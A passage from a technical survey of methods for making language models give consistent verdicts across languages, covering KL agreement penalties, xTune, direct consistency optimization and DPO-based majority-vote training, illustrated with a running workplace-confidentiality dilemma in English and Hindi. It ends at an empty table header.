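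The reference penalty needs no labels, and it helps select one of the possible points of agreement. In the running example, using the earlier formula with the trained distribution as P, the penalty is 0.53 if both languages move to 0.50 and 0.34 if both move to 0.71. If the team also applies it to ordinary prompts, it helps preserve the model's fluency and its behaviour on unrelated requests. The drawback is that the penalty also preserves the original disagreement.

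### Weight and temperature

A simple way to set the weight λ is to make the task loss and the weighted agreement loss equal at the start of training. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), a study of medical questions, sets the weight to the initial task loss divided by the initial divergence. With a task loss of 0.69 and a divergence of 0.551, the weight would be about 1.25. But for Hindi and Swahili, whose initial divergence is only 0.005, the same rule would give a weight above 100, and most of the training effort would go toward closing a gap that no user would notice.

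The effect of KL order in the agreement penalty depends on that penalty's weight. When the agreement and reference penalties have equal weights, the Hindi probability is 0.71 with reverse KL, as calculated earlier, and 0.66 with forward KL. When the agreement weight is four times as large, the probabilities are 0.84 and 0.83, so the order makes little difference.

Temperature softens the distributions before the comparison. The program divides every label score by a number τ and then converts the scores to probabilities:

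$$p_\tau(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u/\tau}}$$

Here z<sub>v</sub> is the score for verdict v. *Cross-Lingual Attention Distillation with Personality-Informed Generative Augmentation for Multilingual Personality Recognition* (2026) uses this formula to train classifiers for several languages to predict yes-or-no personality labels from a teacher model. With τ = 2, the English 0.90 becomes 0.75 and the Hindi 0.40 becomes 0.45. The gradient on the Hindi log-odds drops from 0.50 to 0.15 in magnitude, so the loss weight has to rise to compensate. Softening adds little with two labels and is most useful with four or five, where it gives the unlikely verdicts more influence on training.

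### The 2021 method

Penalties of this kind predate chat models. *Consistency Regularization for Cross-Lingual Fine-Tuning* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) introduced xTune, a method meant to help a model trained mainly on English examples work well in other languages. It was designed for XLM-R, a multilingual model that labels text but does not write answers.

xTune has two penalties. The example-level penalty compares the model's predictions on a text and on an altered version of it, such as a machine translation or a sentence with some words swapped for foreign ones. It adds the KL divergences in both orders and blocks the gradient on the first distribution in each. In the running example, this leaves a push of 0.50 on Hindi and an equal and opposite push of 0.50 on English. If the log-odds could move freely, the languages would meet halfway between them, at a probability of 0.71. Without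 the blocks, the pushes would be 1.12 on Hindi and 0.73 on English, so the less certain language would do more of the moving. In the experiments, removing the blocks lowered the average score by 0.5 points.

For the model-level penalty, Zheng and colleagues trained one model and froze it, then trained a second model on the enlarged dataset with a KL penalty for departing from the frozen model's predictions on the same text. This resembles a reference penalty, except that the frozen model has already learned the task. Because the penalty compares predictions on identical text, it also works for tasks such as labelling each word's part of speech, where a translation has different words in different places.

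Zheng and colleagues tested xTune on seven datasets from XTREME, a benchmark of classification, word labelling and question answering. With only English training examples, xTune raised the average score of the large XLM-R model from 70.0 to 74.9. With machine-translated training data added, it reached 76.5, compared with 74.4 for the best earlier method.

The penalty's share of the gain is clearest on XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Of the seven tasks, this is the closest to choosing a verdict. The smaller XLM-R model scored 74.9 percent after training on English alone. Adding the translated examples raised the score by 3.9 points to 78.8, and adding the example-level penalty raised it another 1.7 points to 80.5.

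Even those 1.7 points may have little to do with agreement between languages. In *Regularising Fisher Information Improves Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Cooper Stickland and Murray (2021) suggest that consistency losses may work by making the model's outputs less sensitive to small changes in its parameters, which makes it less likely to memorize the training data. They describe their results as initial, but if they are right, an accuracy gain from an agreement loss doesn't prove that the model has transferred anything from one language to another.

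Unlike moral questions, XNLI also has correct labels that are the same in every language, so an agreement penalty usually pulls toward a label that the task loss supports too. On the confidentiality question, the penalty would pull toward whichever verdict happened to be most probable across the languages or in the anchor.

### Penalties in models that write answers

The Arabic medical study applies a one-way KL penalty to a modern generative model, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Before training, the model failed in Arabic on 29.6 percent of the questions it had answered correctly in English. The researchers trained it on 17,860 Arabic multiple-choice questions and their machine translations into English. The penalty was forward KL, with the English distribution as the target and its gradient blocked.

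They applied the penalty inside the network and not at the output. At layer 34 of 40, they converted the model's internal state into a prediction of the next token, and compared those predictions for the Arabic and English prompts. Training adjusted only layers 1 to 34, through small added matrices that leave the original weights alone. The study ran the same setup without the penalty, and also with the penalty at the final layer, which allows a fairly direct comparison:

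| Accuracy in Arabic (%) | MedAraBench | MedArabiQ | AraSTEM | ArabicMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6 | 51.5 | 62.6 | 55.2 |
| Task loss only | 62.5 | 58.0 | 63.1 | 61.4 |
| Task loss and KL at layer 34 | 62.1 | 60.0 | 65.1 | 61.6 |
| Task loss and KL at layer 40 | 59.9 | 53.0 | 62.5 | 60.8 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from ordinary training on Arabic questions. The penalty at layer 34 added about one point on average. Applying the penalty at the final layer, the closest equivalent to comparing verdict distributions, gave worse results on all four tests than using no penalty. These single runs at slightly different learning rates are inconclusive, but they don't support the idea that matching English output probabilities makes answers more accurate.

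Another comparison in the same paper makes the penalty look much better, but the difference is probably due to the learning rate rather than the penalty. When training adjusted all 40 layers, MedAraBench accuracy was 42.6 percent without the penalty and 61.9 percent with it. The run without the penalty seems to have used a learning rate about 14 times as high, and its free-text answers degenerated into repetition.

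*Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* credits the penalty with preserving the quality of short free-text answers, because an automatic measure of similarity to the reference answer was 57.9 with the penalty and 45.7 without it. However, a language model judge marked 29.7 percent of answers correct with the penalty and 35.3 percent without it. The judge's result deserves more weight because, in the study's own check, its scores tracked human ratings more closely than the similarity measure did.

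Comparing whole answers is harder than comparing labels, because the fifth token of a Hindi explanation has no counterpart in the English one. *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for mathematics with a method called COPSD, which uses one model as both student and teacher. The student receives a problem in, say, Yoruba and writes a solution. The teacher receives the same problem along with its English version and an English reference solution, and assigns its own probabilities to each next token in the student's text. Both distributions then refer to the same position in the same text, so the program can compute a reverse KL penalty at every token. The teacher stays fixed, and the gradient flows only through the student.

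They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 500 problems translated into 17 African languages. They tested the models on AfriMGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems per language, and counted a problem as solved if any of 12 attempts was correct. They also trained the models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, rewarding correct final answers.

| Problems solved in 12 attempts (%) | Before training | GRPO | COPSD |
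|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.11 | 9.18 | 15.53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.20 | 19.36 | 20.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.41 | 19.22 | 23.55 |

These are real gains in a setting where reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing, probably because a model that rarely solves a problem rarely earns a reward. But the gains are uneven, and the 8B model's Swahili score, the highest of any language, fell from 69.2 to 66.8. Scores during training also rose with the share of answers in the required format, so some of the improvement may reflect better formatting rather than better mathematics. Solving a problem once in 12 attempts is also weak evidence of consistency, which depends on how often the model gives each answer.

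For normative tasks, the larger obstacle is the reference solution. In mathematics, a teacher model given the solution has information the student lacks. On the confidentiality question, a reference solution would be somebody's moral argument, and the method would train the model to reason toward it in Hindi. If the teacher were shown only the English question, its only advantage would be a better understanding of English. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a related design to refusals.

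Another option is to compare only the model's final answers. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) samples many solutions in each language, counts the final answers, and trains the model's answers in each language toward either the English counts or the combined counts from all languages. This suits moral questions better because the model can still reason freely in each language.

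Agreement may not extend beyond the training data. In a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested a Jensen-Shannon penalty between differently worded versions of the same English-style task prompt, on four models from two families. The penalty enforced consistency on the training distribution, but this did not transfer to other tasks. Translations differ more than paraphrases do, so training a model with an agreement loss on workplace dilemmas could easily leave it just as inconsistent about medical ones.

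### Is matching probabilities too strict?

The most serious technical objection to agreement losses is that a probability reflects more than the model's opinion. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 12B, which assigns the continuation " Paris." a probability of 0.8991 after "The capital of France is" but 0.1283 after the German equivalent, "Die Hauptstadt Frankreichs ist". The paper argues that wording and tokenization (how a model splits text into pieces) cause such differences even when the meaning is the same, so forcing the probabilities to match would align the model badly.

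If we treat " Paris." as one outcome in this example and everything else as another, the forward KL from English to German is about 1.53, nearly three times the 0.551 between the English and Hindi verdicts on the confidentiality question. But nothing suggests that the model is less certain of France's capital in German. The remaining 87 percent of the German probability could be spread over continuations such as "Paris" followed by a comma, or "the city of Paris". A penalty on exact sentences would then mostly penalize differences in wording and punctuation.

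Shared labels remove most of this problem. Suppose the model must choose between Paris and Rome, and gives Rome a probability of 0.001 in English and 0.0005 in German. After rescaling over the two options, Paris has 0.999 in English and 0.996 in German, and the divergence drops from 1.53 to about 0.001. Different ways of phrasing the answer no longer affect the divergence. Using the same letter in both prompts also avoids most differences in tokenization, but these would return if the labels were "acceptable" in English and its translation in Hindi.

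However, rescaling can hide how little probability the model gave the two answer letters. If a Hindi prompt leads the model to start an explanation instead of a label, the letters might share only 2 percent of the total probability, and a verdict of 0.40 would be based on that 2 percent. One safeguard is to record the letters' combined probability before rescaling and discard pairs where it is small. The model may also favour the letter "A" more strongly in Hindi than in English, whatever the question. An established correction, which Sadrieh describes, is to replace the question with a meaningless input such as "N/A", see which answer the model prefers, and adjust for that preference. This would have to be done separately for each language.

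Disagreement between languages also remains after differences in wording are removed. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) repeatedly asked four models open-ended factual questions and converted the answers in every language to a standard English form. The average Jensen-Shannon distance between languages still ranged from 0.126 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.282 for Bulgarian and Korean. Some of that distance is noise, since ten samples at each of two temperature settings would differ even if the underlying distributions were identical. But noise alone is unlikely to explain why the distance was about 0.13 for capitals and 0.41 for people's occupations.

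Shared labels can't remove differences in confidence between languages. A model may, for example, be less confident in all its verdicts in Hindi. Comparing rankings, as Lim and colleagues do when they measure consistency, addresses this, but a ranking changes in jumps and so provides no gradient to train on. Liu, Qi and colleagues instead allow each language its own temperature in their definition of consistency, so two distributions can count as consistent when one is a sharper version of the other.

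With only two labels, that allowance is so generous that any two languages that favour the same verdict count as perfectly consistent, because a suitable temperature can turn 0.60 into 0.90 or any other probability above one half. It can't turn 0.40 into 0.90, so the running example still counts as a disagreement. Whether 0.60 and 0.90 should count as agreement depends on how people use the model. If it always outputs the likelier verdict, English and Hindi speakers both get "acceptable". If it samples its answers, as chatbots often do, English speakers get "not acceptable" one time in ten and Hindi speakers four times in ten.

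## Direct consistency optimization

Direct consistency optimization (DCO) is a training method whose definition of consistency allows each language its own temperature. Liu, Qi and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the original model gave an answer in different languages, then train the model toward the product. The method needs no answer key, which makes it attractive for moral questions. An earlier version of the paper, *Optimizing Language Models for Crosslingual Knowledge Consistency*, derives DCO from reinforcement learning theory, while the later version bases it on translation.

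### The round trip

One way to get an English answer to the confidentiality question is to ask the model in English. Another is to translate the question into Hindi, let the model answer in Hindi, and translate the answer back into English. If the model is consistent, both methods give the same distribution of English answers.

Write E for the distribution from the direct route and R for the one from the round trip. If the answers are shared labels and the translation is sound, the return journey changes nothing, and R is just the Hindi verdict distribution, with 0.40 for "acceptable". With free text, R also picks up the variation that translation adds in both directions, so it is usually more spread out than E. Liu and colleagues therefore ask only that E be close to some sharpened or flattened version of R:

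$$D_f\left(E \,\|\, R_T\right) \le \varepsilon, \qquad R_T(v) \propto R(v)^{T}$$

The same must hold for a round trip that starts in Hindi. D<sub>f</sub> can be any of a family of divergence measures that includes KL in both orders, and ε is the tolerance. Liu and colleagues call T a temperature, but it is an exponent. Raising it therefore sharpens the distribution, whereas raising the earlier τ softened it. With T = 2, for example, a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.69.

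### The objective and its optimum

The training objective, penalized consistency optimization (PCO), has one part for each language. The English part is

$$\text{loss}_E = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, E) - s_E \sum_v p(v)\ln R(v)$$

Here p is the English distribution of the model in training, and E and R both come from the frozen reference model. The first term keeps the English verdicts close to the original ones. The second rewards the model for assigning probability to the verdicts the frozen model favoured on the round trip, and the strength s<sub>E</sub> sets the weight of this reward. (Liu and colleagues write the strengths as β, which in the earlier general formula was the weight on closeness to the reference model.) Because E and R are fixed in advance, the model cannot take the shortcut of answering "acceptable" to everything.

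To find the minimum, combine the logarithms:

$$\text{loss}_E = \sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{E(v)\,R(v)^{s_E}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^{*}) - \ln Z$$

$$p^{*}(v) = \frac{E(v)\,R(v)^{s_E}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_v E(v)\,R(v)^{s_E}$$

Training can't change Z, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions are identical. The optimum is therefore p*, which is the original English distribution times the round-trip distribution raised to the power of the strength, rescaled to add up to 1. p* is close to the original English distribution when the strength is near zero, and puts almost all the probability on the verdict that the round trip favours when the strength is very large.

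With two verdicts, it is easier to work in odds, the probability of "acceptable" divided by the probability of "not acceptable". The English odds are 0.90/0.10 = 9 and the Hindi odds are 0.40/0.60 = 2/3. With both strengths at 1, the English odds become 9 × 2/3 = 6 and the Hindi odds become 2/3 × 9 = 6, so both languages give "acceptable" a probability of 6/7, or 0.857. The Hindi verdict changes to "acceptable", and the English verdict stays the same with a slightly lower probability.

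In the earlier calculation, an agreement loss with equal weights took Hindi only to 0.71. PCO gives a different result because its reward leaves out the p(v) ln p(v) part of a KL agreement term, which favours spreading probability over several verdicts. The 0.71 comes from the geometric mean of the two distributions, which has odds of √6. Liu and colleagues also describe their optimum as a weighted geometric mean, but with both strengths at 1 its odds are 6, the square of that mean's odds, so it is more certain.

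### Fitting the optimum without fresh answers

Minimizing PCO directly requires the model to generate new answers at every training step, which is slow and gives noisy gradients. DCO avoids this because the formula already gives the optimum that training should reach. The idea comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which also uses a known optimum to train a model to favour the preferred answer of a pair.

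Taking logarithms of the optimum gives ln E(v) + s<sub>E</sub> ln R(v) − ln Z. The first two terms only require the frozen model to score a given answer in each language. Z is harder, because for free text it is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. DCO leaves it out and fits the model's raw scores, or logits, to the rest:

$$\sum_v \left|\, z(v) - \ln E(v) - s_E \ln R(v) \,\right|$$

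Here z(v) is the score the model in training gives answer v. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so omitting Z doesn't affect them. Hindi has a matching sum, and training lowers the average of both sums over all the questions. Liu and colleagues also tried a version based on squared differences, but it did worse in preliminary tests.

In the running example, the target scores are ln 0.90 + ln 0.40 = −1.02 for "acceptable" and ln 0.10 + ln 0.60 = −2.81 for "not acceptable", a gap of 1.79, or ln 6. The gap starts at 2.20 in English and −0.41 in Hindi, so it has to fall by 0.41 in English and rise by 2.20 in Hindi. The change in each language equals the other language's original log-odds.

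The training data are parallel questions with parallel candidate answers, and the correct candidate doesn't need to be labeled. In most experiments, Liu and colleagues sampled two candidates per question.

### When the languages agree exactly

Liu and colleagues prove that the optimum is exactly consistent, in the round-trip sense, under two conditions. The first is that the two strengths, s<sub>E</sub> and s<sub>H</sub>, multiply to 1. English ends with odds of 9 × (2/3)<sup>s<sub>E</sub></sup>, and Hindi with odds of (2/3) × 9<sup>s<sub>H</sub></sup>. Raising the Hindi odds to the power s<sub>E</sub> gives (2/3)<sup>s<sub>E</sub></sup> × 9<sup>s<sub>E</sub>s<sub>H</sub></sup>, which equals the English odds if s<sub>E</sub>s<sub>H</sub> = 1. One distribution is then a sharpened or flattened copy of the other. The same result holds for any number of labels.

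| English strength | Hindi strength | "Acceptable" in English | "Acceptable" in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.896 | almost 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.896 | 0.454 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.441 | almost 1 |

The first two rows satisfy the condition. In the third, the strengths are too small, so the languages still disagree. In the fourth, the strengths are so large that English and Hindi overshoot and swap sides. The unequal strengths in the second row are useful when one language is much weaker, and Liu and colleagues used them to protect English while training Swahili and Yoruba.

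The second condition is that translation is invertible, meaning that every sentence has one counterpart and translating it there and back returns the original. Real translation often isn't invertible. Swahili, for example, uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a story about a female colleague can come back about a male one. Shared answer letters and a fixed set of parallel questions largely satisfy the condition. When translation isn't invertible, Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the round trip from samples.

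Invertible translation can still be wrong. A translator that always turned "must not" into the German for "need not", and always turned it back again, would satisfy the invertibility condition. The theorem would then guarantee that the model gives the same verdict on a ban in English and on an exemption in German. So the bilingual check on the training questions is still necessary.

### Three or more languages

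The extension is simple. For each language m, the optimum multiplies the original distribution by a round-trip distribution for every other language n:

$$p_m^{*}(v) \propto p_m^{\mathrm{ref}}(v)\prod_{n \ne m} R_{mn}(v)^{s_{mn}}$$

R<sub>mn</sub> is the distribution in language m after a round trip through language n, and s<sub>mn</sub> is its strength. Adding Swahili to the running example, with a probability of 0.35 and odds of about 0.54, makes the product 9 × 0.67 × 0.54, or about 3.2. All three languages would move to a probability of 0.76. A majority vote would have given "not acceptable", since two of the three languages originally leaned that way, but the English odds of 9 were high enough to outweigh them.

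Exact consistency now requires more than each pair of strengths multiplying to 1. If English gives Hindi a strength of 2 and Hindi gives Swahili a strength of 2, English has to give Swahili a strength of 4. A team can choose one number for each language, but every strength must then be the ratio of two of those numbers. The translations also have to agree, so that translating from Hindi to Swahili through English gives the same sentence as translating directly.

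### How multiplication sharpens a verdict

Multiplication changes verdicts even when there is no disagreement to remove. Suppose that a model gives "acceptable" the same probability in every language. An agreement loss would be zero and would leave the model alone. DCO with all strengths at 1 would still push the probability away from one half:

| Original probability in every language | Optimum with 2 languages | With 3 languages | With 12 languages |
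|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.93 | above 0.999 |

The product treats each language as an independent source of evidence. If 12 people answered a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, their unanimous answer would deserve a lot of confidence. But Lim and colleagues found shared mistakes across languages, which show that 12 languages in one model are not independent, so the product may count a single opinion 12 times.

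Sharpening does little harm to accuracy on factual questions because it doesn't change which answer is most likely. But on a contested moral question, the probabilities are part of the answer. If a probability of 0.60 fairly reflects how divided people are, a model that assigns 0.99 misrepresents that division in every language, and more consistently than before.

Allowing the languages to differ in sharpness causes a second problem. With strengths of 0.1 and 10, the English probability of "acceptable" stays near 0.90, while the Hindi odds become about 2.3 billion to one. The definition counts this pair as exactly consistent, even though Hindi speakers would practically never get the verdict "not acceptable". The same problem occurs with three labels. If English ends at 0.45 for "acceptable", 0.40 for "reasonable people disagree" and 0.15 for "not acceptable", the matching Hindi distribution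 is 0.76, 0.24 and practically zero.

One way to fix this for two languages at equal strength would be to halve the target log-odds. That turns the product back into a geometric mean, so the confidentiality question ends at 0.71 in both languages, and a probability that starts at 0.60 in both languages stays at 0.60.

### Results on knowledge questions

Liu and colleagues tested DCO on nine models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Aya families. They used three sets of parallel questions that together cover 26 languages. MMMLU is a general-knowledge exam with four options per question, which human translators put into 14 languages. XCSQA has commonsense questions with five options. Each BMLAMA question gives the start of a sentence, such as "Berlin is the capital of", and a list of words that might complete it. All three sets have answer keys. MMMLU's subjects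 include professional law, moral disputes and moral scenarios, but Liu and colleagues don't report separate results for them.

In the main experiment, they trained five of the models on 12 languages of MMMLU at once. The table shows consistency from 0 to 100. This measures how similarly a model ranks the answer options in two languages, averaged over all language pairs. Unlike DCO, DPO used the correct answers in training.

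| Model | Before training | DCO | DPO | DPO, then DCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.6 | +10.6 | +12.3 | +13.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 73.6 | +6.5 | +6.5 | +10.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.1 | +2.7 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 72.2 | +5.3 | +1.3 | +3.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 60.9 | +9.4 | +10.1 | +13.8 |

DCO trains without correct answers, yet it nearly matched DPO on three models, tied with it on one and beat it on Aya. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers raised consistency by at most 4.3 points. CALM, which trains on majority votes, did worse than DCO on all five models. The paper says the two-stage recipe gave the highest consistency on every model, but DCO alone did better on Aya.

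DCO also raised accuracy, by 0.4 to 7.5 points in English and by an average of 0.5 to 9.6 points in the other 11 languages. Outside English, DPO raised it more, by 2.5 to 13.9 points, as expected of a method that trains on the correct answers. Liu and colleagues left Swahili and Yoruba out of this experiment because most of the models did little better than guessing in those languages. The main results therefore come from languages that the models already handled fairly well.

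Liu and colleagues also trained each of the nine models on English and one other language at a time. Consistency with English rose in 376 of the 378 combinations of model, dataset and language. The gains were largest on BMLAMA, at 12 to 17 points for the five models above, and accuracy outside English rose by about as much. They suggest that BMLAMA benefits because its answers are concrete words rather than option letters. Another likely reason is that the models had much more knowledge in English than in the other languages, so there was more to transfer. Training can also work without English. With Qwen2.5-14B on BMLAMA, training on Korean and French alone raised accuracy from 41 to 52 percent in Korean and from 37 to 54 percent in French.

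Higher consistency did not always bring better answers. When Llama3.1-8B was trained on English and Swahili commonsense questions, its consistency rose from 37 to 61, but its Swahili accuracy rose only from 27 to 29 percent (guessing would give 20). Very little of the added agreement can have come from more correct Swahili answers.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also found large but uneven gains. DCO raised a Qwen2.5 model's consistency by 10.1 points and its accuracy by 5.2 points on average over 16 languages, but accuracy fell by 4.5 points in one language and rose by 20 in another.

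The theorem describes the ideal end point of training, but real training stops well short of it. Liu and colleagues calculated that Qwen2.5-14B would answer 77.0 percent of MMMLU questions correctly at the exact optimum. After joint training, the model reached 76.5 percent in English and an average of 67.7 percent in the other languages, up from 58.1. Its consistency score was 79.2, whereas the optimum would score 100 because the model would have the same distribution in every language.

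### Transfer from one subject to others

For moral questions, transfer matters more than performance on familiar material, because users will bring dilemmas that no training set contains. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with DCO on 390 questions about high school microeconomics and then tested it on other subjects:

| Test subject | Change in consistency with English | Change in accuracy outside English |
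|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | +10.9 | +3.8 |
| Medical genetics | +10.3 | +7.0 |
| High school mathematics | +11.3 | +6.8 |
| College mathematics | +11.4 | +12.4 |
| High school world history | +3.1 | −0.1 |

The first four rows are the paper's main evidence for transfer. World history appears only in its appendix, and the last row averages the per-language results given there. Microeconomics has little to do with anatomy, so something more general than economic knowledge must have carried over.

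Part of the gain from direct consistency optimization (DCO) may have come from the multiple-choice format. Before any training, Qwen2.5-14B scored 4 to 7 points lower on MMMLU in Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese than Qwen2.5-7B, a model half its size. The lower scores probably reflect difficulty giving answers as letters rather than less knowledge in all four languages. When Liu and colleagues trained the models on English and one other language, DCO raised the 14B model's scores in those four languages by 11 to 13 points and the 7B model's by less than 2. An improvement in giving answers as letters would carry over to any test with four options.

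The world history results fit this explanation, because the model already scored above 80 percent in Portuguese, Italian and French and had little to repair in its answer format. The evidence is not conclusive, since high starting scores also leave less room for other improvements. But Sadrieh's agreement penalty for paraphrases did not transfer to new tasks at all, and a repaired format would explain why DCO seemed to do so much better. A team that wants to know whether agreement on workplace dilemmas spreads to medical ones would have to test it on dilemmas, preferably with free-text answers.

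### When the model writes out its reasoning

DCO scores fixed candidate answers, but chatbots usually write an explanation before answering. To test whether the same objective works with explanations, Liu and colleagues optimized PCO directly, generating new answers during training. They tested this only in English and Chinese, with two models, on MMMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

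Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 3.9 points in every case. Liu and colleagues measured consistency as the share of questions answered correctly in both languages, among those the model answered correctly in at least one. That share rose by 0.9 to 3.4 points. They call this an initial exploration. The measure would not suit moral dilemmas because it requires an answer key, ignores whether wrong answers match, and tends to rise when a model simply gets better at mathematics.

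### Is the more confident language right?

Surprisingly, the method makes a model more accurate without access to correct answers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how multiplying the odds weights each language. A language in which the model is unsure has odds close to 1 and barely changes the product, while one in which it is confident changes it a lot. If models are usually unsure when they are wrong, the product will tend to favor the right answer.

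To check this, they measured entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly over the options. Qwen2.5-14B's entropy on MMMLU averaged 0.41 on questions it answered correctly and 0.98 on those it got wrong. (Four equally likely options would give 1.39 in nats.) The standard deviations were 0.41 and 0.33, so some wrong answers were quite confident.

This comparison doesn't quite test the explanation. Some questions are easy in every language and others are hard in every language, and that alone would make correct answers more confident on average. DCO depends on which language is more confident when two of them disagree about the same question. The 77.0 percent for the exact product is better evidence, since it exceeds the original model's 72.5 percent in English, its best language. So on knowledge questions, the more confident language does seem more likely to be right.

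For normative questions, there are good reasons to doubt that DCO would favor the language the model understands best. A model can be confident in a language it understands poorly. Most of Farid and colleagues' models scored far below chance on moral questions in Hindi, which can happen when a model gives the same answer to everything. Suppose such a model gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.02 in Hindi whatever the question, and 0.80 in English on a question where "acceptable" matches the human labels. DCO with equal strengths would bring both languages to about 0.08, so the Hindi answer would prevail because the model was more certain in Hindi, even though it understood Hindi less well.

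A mistranslation can do the same. In the earlier example of the loose machine guard, a faulty translation led the model to give "acceptable" a probability of 0.15 in English and 0.90 in German. The normalized product is 0.61 for both languages, so the model would learn to approve something in English that the rule forbids.

Even when the model understands both versions perfectly, it is unclear what its confidence means. The 0.90 for warning the colleague might come from many English texts that praise whistleblowers, while the Hindi figure could be near 0.40 because the model saw less Hindi text on the subject, or text that gives serious weight to both sides. Multiplying the two probabilities would give English more influence because of what people wrote and which texts the developer collected. A divided Hindi answer might even be the better one, but DCO would treat it as weak evidence. Liu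 and colleagues warn that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase legitimate differences between languages and cultures.

Legal questions that name their jurisdiction are a more promising case, because lawyers can supply the correct verdicts for a sample of them. Before training, a team could collect the questions on which two languages disagree and count how often the more confident language is right. If it is right clearly more than half the time, multiplication should help. The team can't make this count for a moral dilemma, but it could still compare the model's certainty before and after training with how much human judges disagree about the dilemma.

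## Preference pairs that reward matching verdicts

Unlike DCO, preference training can use a chatbot's whole explained answer. It takes two answers to the same prompt and makes one more likely relative to the other. To make verdicts consistent, a team labels as preferred the answer whose verdict matches the model's answers in other languages. Researchers developed the methods below for exam questions, mathematics, computer code and general requests, and none of their experiments was designed to test moral or legal verdicts.

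### The DPO loss

The usual way to train on such pairs is DPO. For a single pair, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

In this formula, x is the prompt, y<sub>w</sub> is the preferred answer and y<sub>l</sub> is the rejected one, while p is the model in training and p<sub>ref</sub> is the frozen reference model. Each logarithm inside the brackets measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of one answer. The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−m</sup>) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, which DPO treats as the predicted probability that y<sub>w</sub> is the better answer. As in the earlier general formula, a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

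Before training, the two models are identical, so the brackets contain zero and the loss is 0.693. If the answers are single labels and training raises the Hindi probability of "acceptable" from 0.40 to 0.90, the brackets contain ln(0.90/0.40) − ln(0.10/0.60), or about 2.60. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the loss is still 0.57, and its gradient on the log-odds is only 13 percent smaller than at the start. An agreement loss with English fixed at 0.90 would have zero gradient at this point. The DPO loss depends only on which answer was preferred, so it keeps pushing the probability toward 1 until training ends.

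The loss also depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, if the rejected one's probability falls more. Some of the methods below therefore add a term that directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer.

### Turning a vote into pairs

Someone has to decide which answer in a pair is better. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *CALM*, left that decision to a vote among the model's own answers:

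1. Ask the model the same multiple-choice question in English, Chinese and French, and sample three explained answers in each language.
2. Count the final choices in all nine answers together. The most common choice wins.
3. Pair a winning answer with a dissenting one. If they are in different languages, translate the winner into the language of the dissenter.
4. Train the model on the pairs with DPO.

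In the running example, suppose a team samples 20 answers per language, and 18 in English, 8 in Hindi and 7 in Swahili conclude "acceptable". Pooling all the answers gives a majority of 33 to 27 for "acceptable". If the team instead takes the majority verdict in each language and counts each language once, "not acceptable" wins 2 to 1, because Hindi and Swahili outnumber English. From the same answers, the counting rule determines which moral verdict the model learns in all three languages.

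The pooled vote also depends on chance. If the team drew 60 new samples from the same model, the vote would favour "not acceptable" roughly 15 percent of the time. With only three samples per language, as in CALM, that would happen 37 percent of the time.

One pair from the pooled vote might look like this:

| Part of the pair | Content (in English here) |
|---|---|
| Prompt, in Hindi | An employee promised to keep quiet about an unsafe machine. May the employee warn a colleague who is about to use it? |
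| Preferred answer, translated from English into Hindi | The colleague could be badly hurt, and that harm outweighs the promise. Verdict: acceptable. |
| Rejected answer, originally in Hindi | The employee gave their word and should first ask the manager to release them from it. Verdict: not acceptable. |

Besides reaching different verdicts, the two answers differ in their reasoning, as one is based on consequences and the other on duty, and only the preferred answer is a translation. If a program picks winners and dissenters at random from the 60 samples, about half of the pairs will prefer an answer translated from English to one originally written in Hindi or Swahili. About three quarters of the pairs will have a translated winner, and none will have a translated loser.

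Pairing every winner with every dissenter would give this question 33 × 27 = 891 pairs, while a question that split 59 to 1 would get 59. The questions that divide the model most would then dominate training, and these may well include the most contested moral questions. Wang and colleagues ended up with 17,244 pairs from about 21,600 medical questions, so they must have kept only a few of the possible pairs. A team that adapts the method to moral questions should cap the number of pairs per question.

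### What CALM achieved

Wang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on MEDQA, a set of medical exam questions from the United States and China, and X-CSQA, a set of commonsense questions in six languages. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on the winning answers without the rejected ones.

| | MEDQA accuracy (%) | X-CSQA accuracy (%) | X-CSQA consistency (%) |
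|---|---|---|---|
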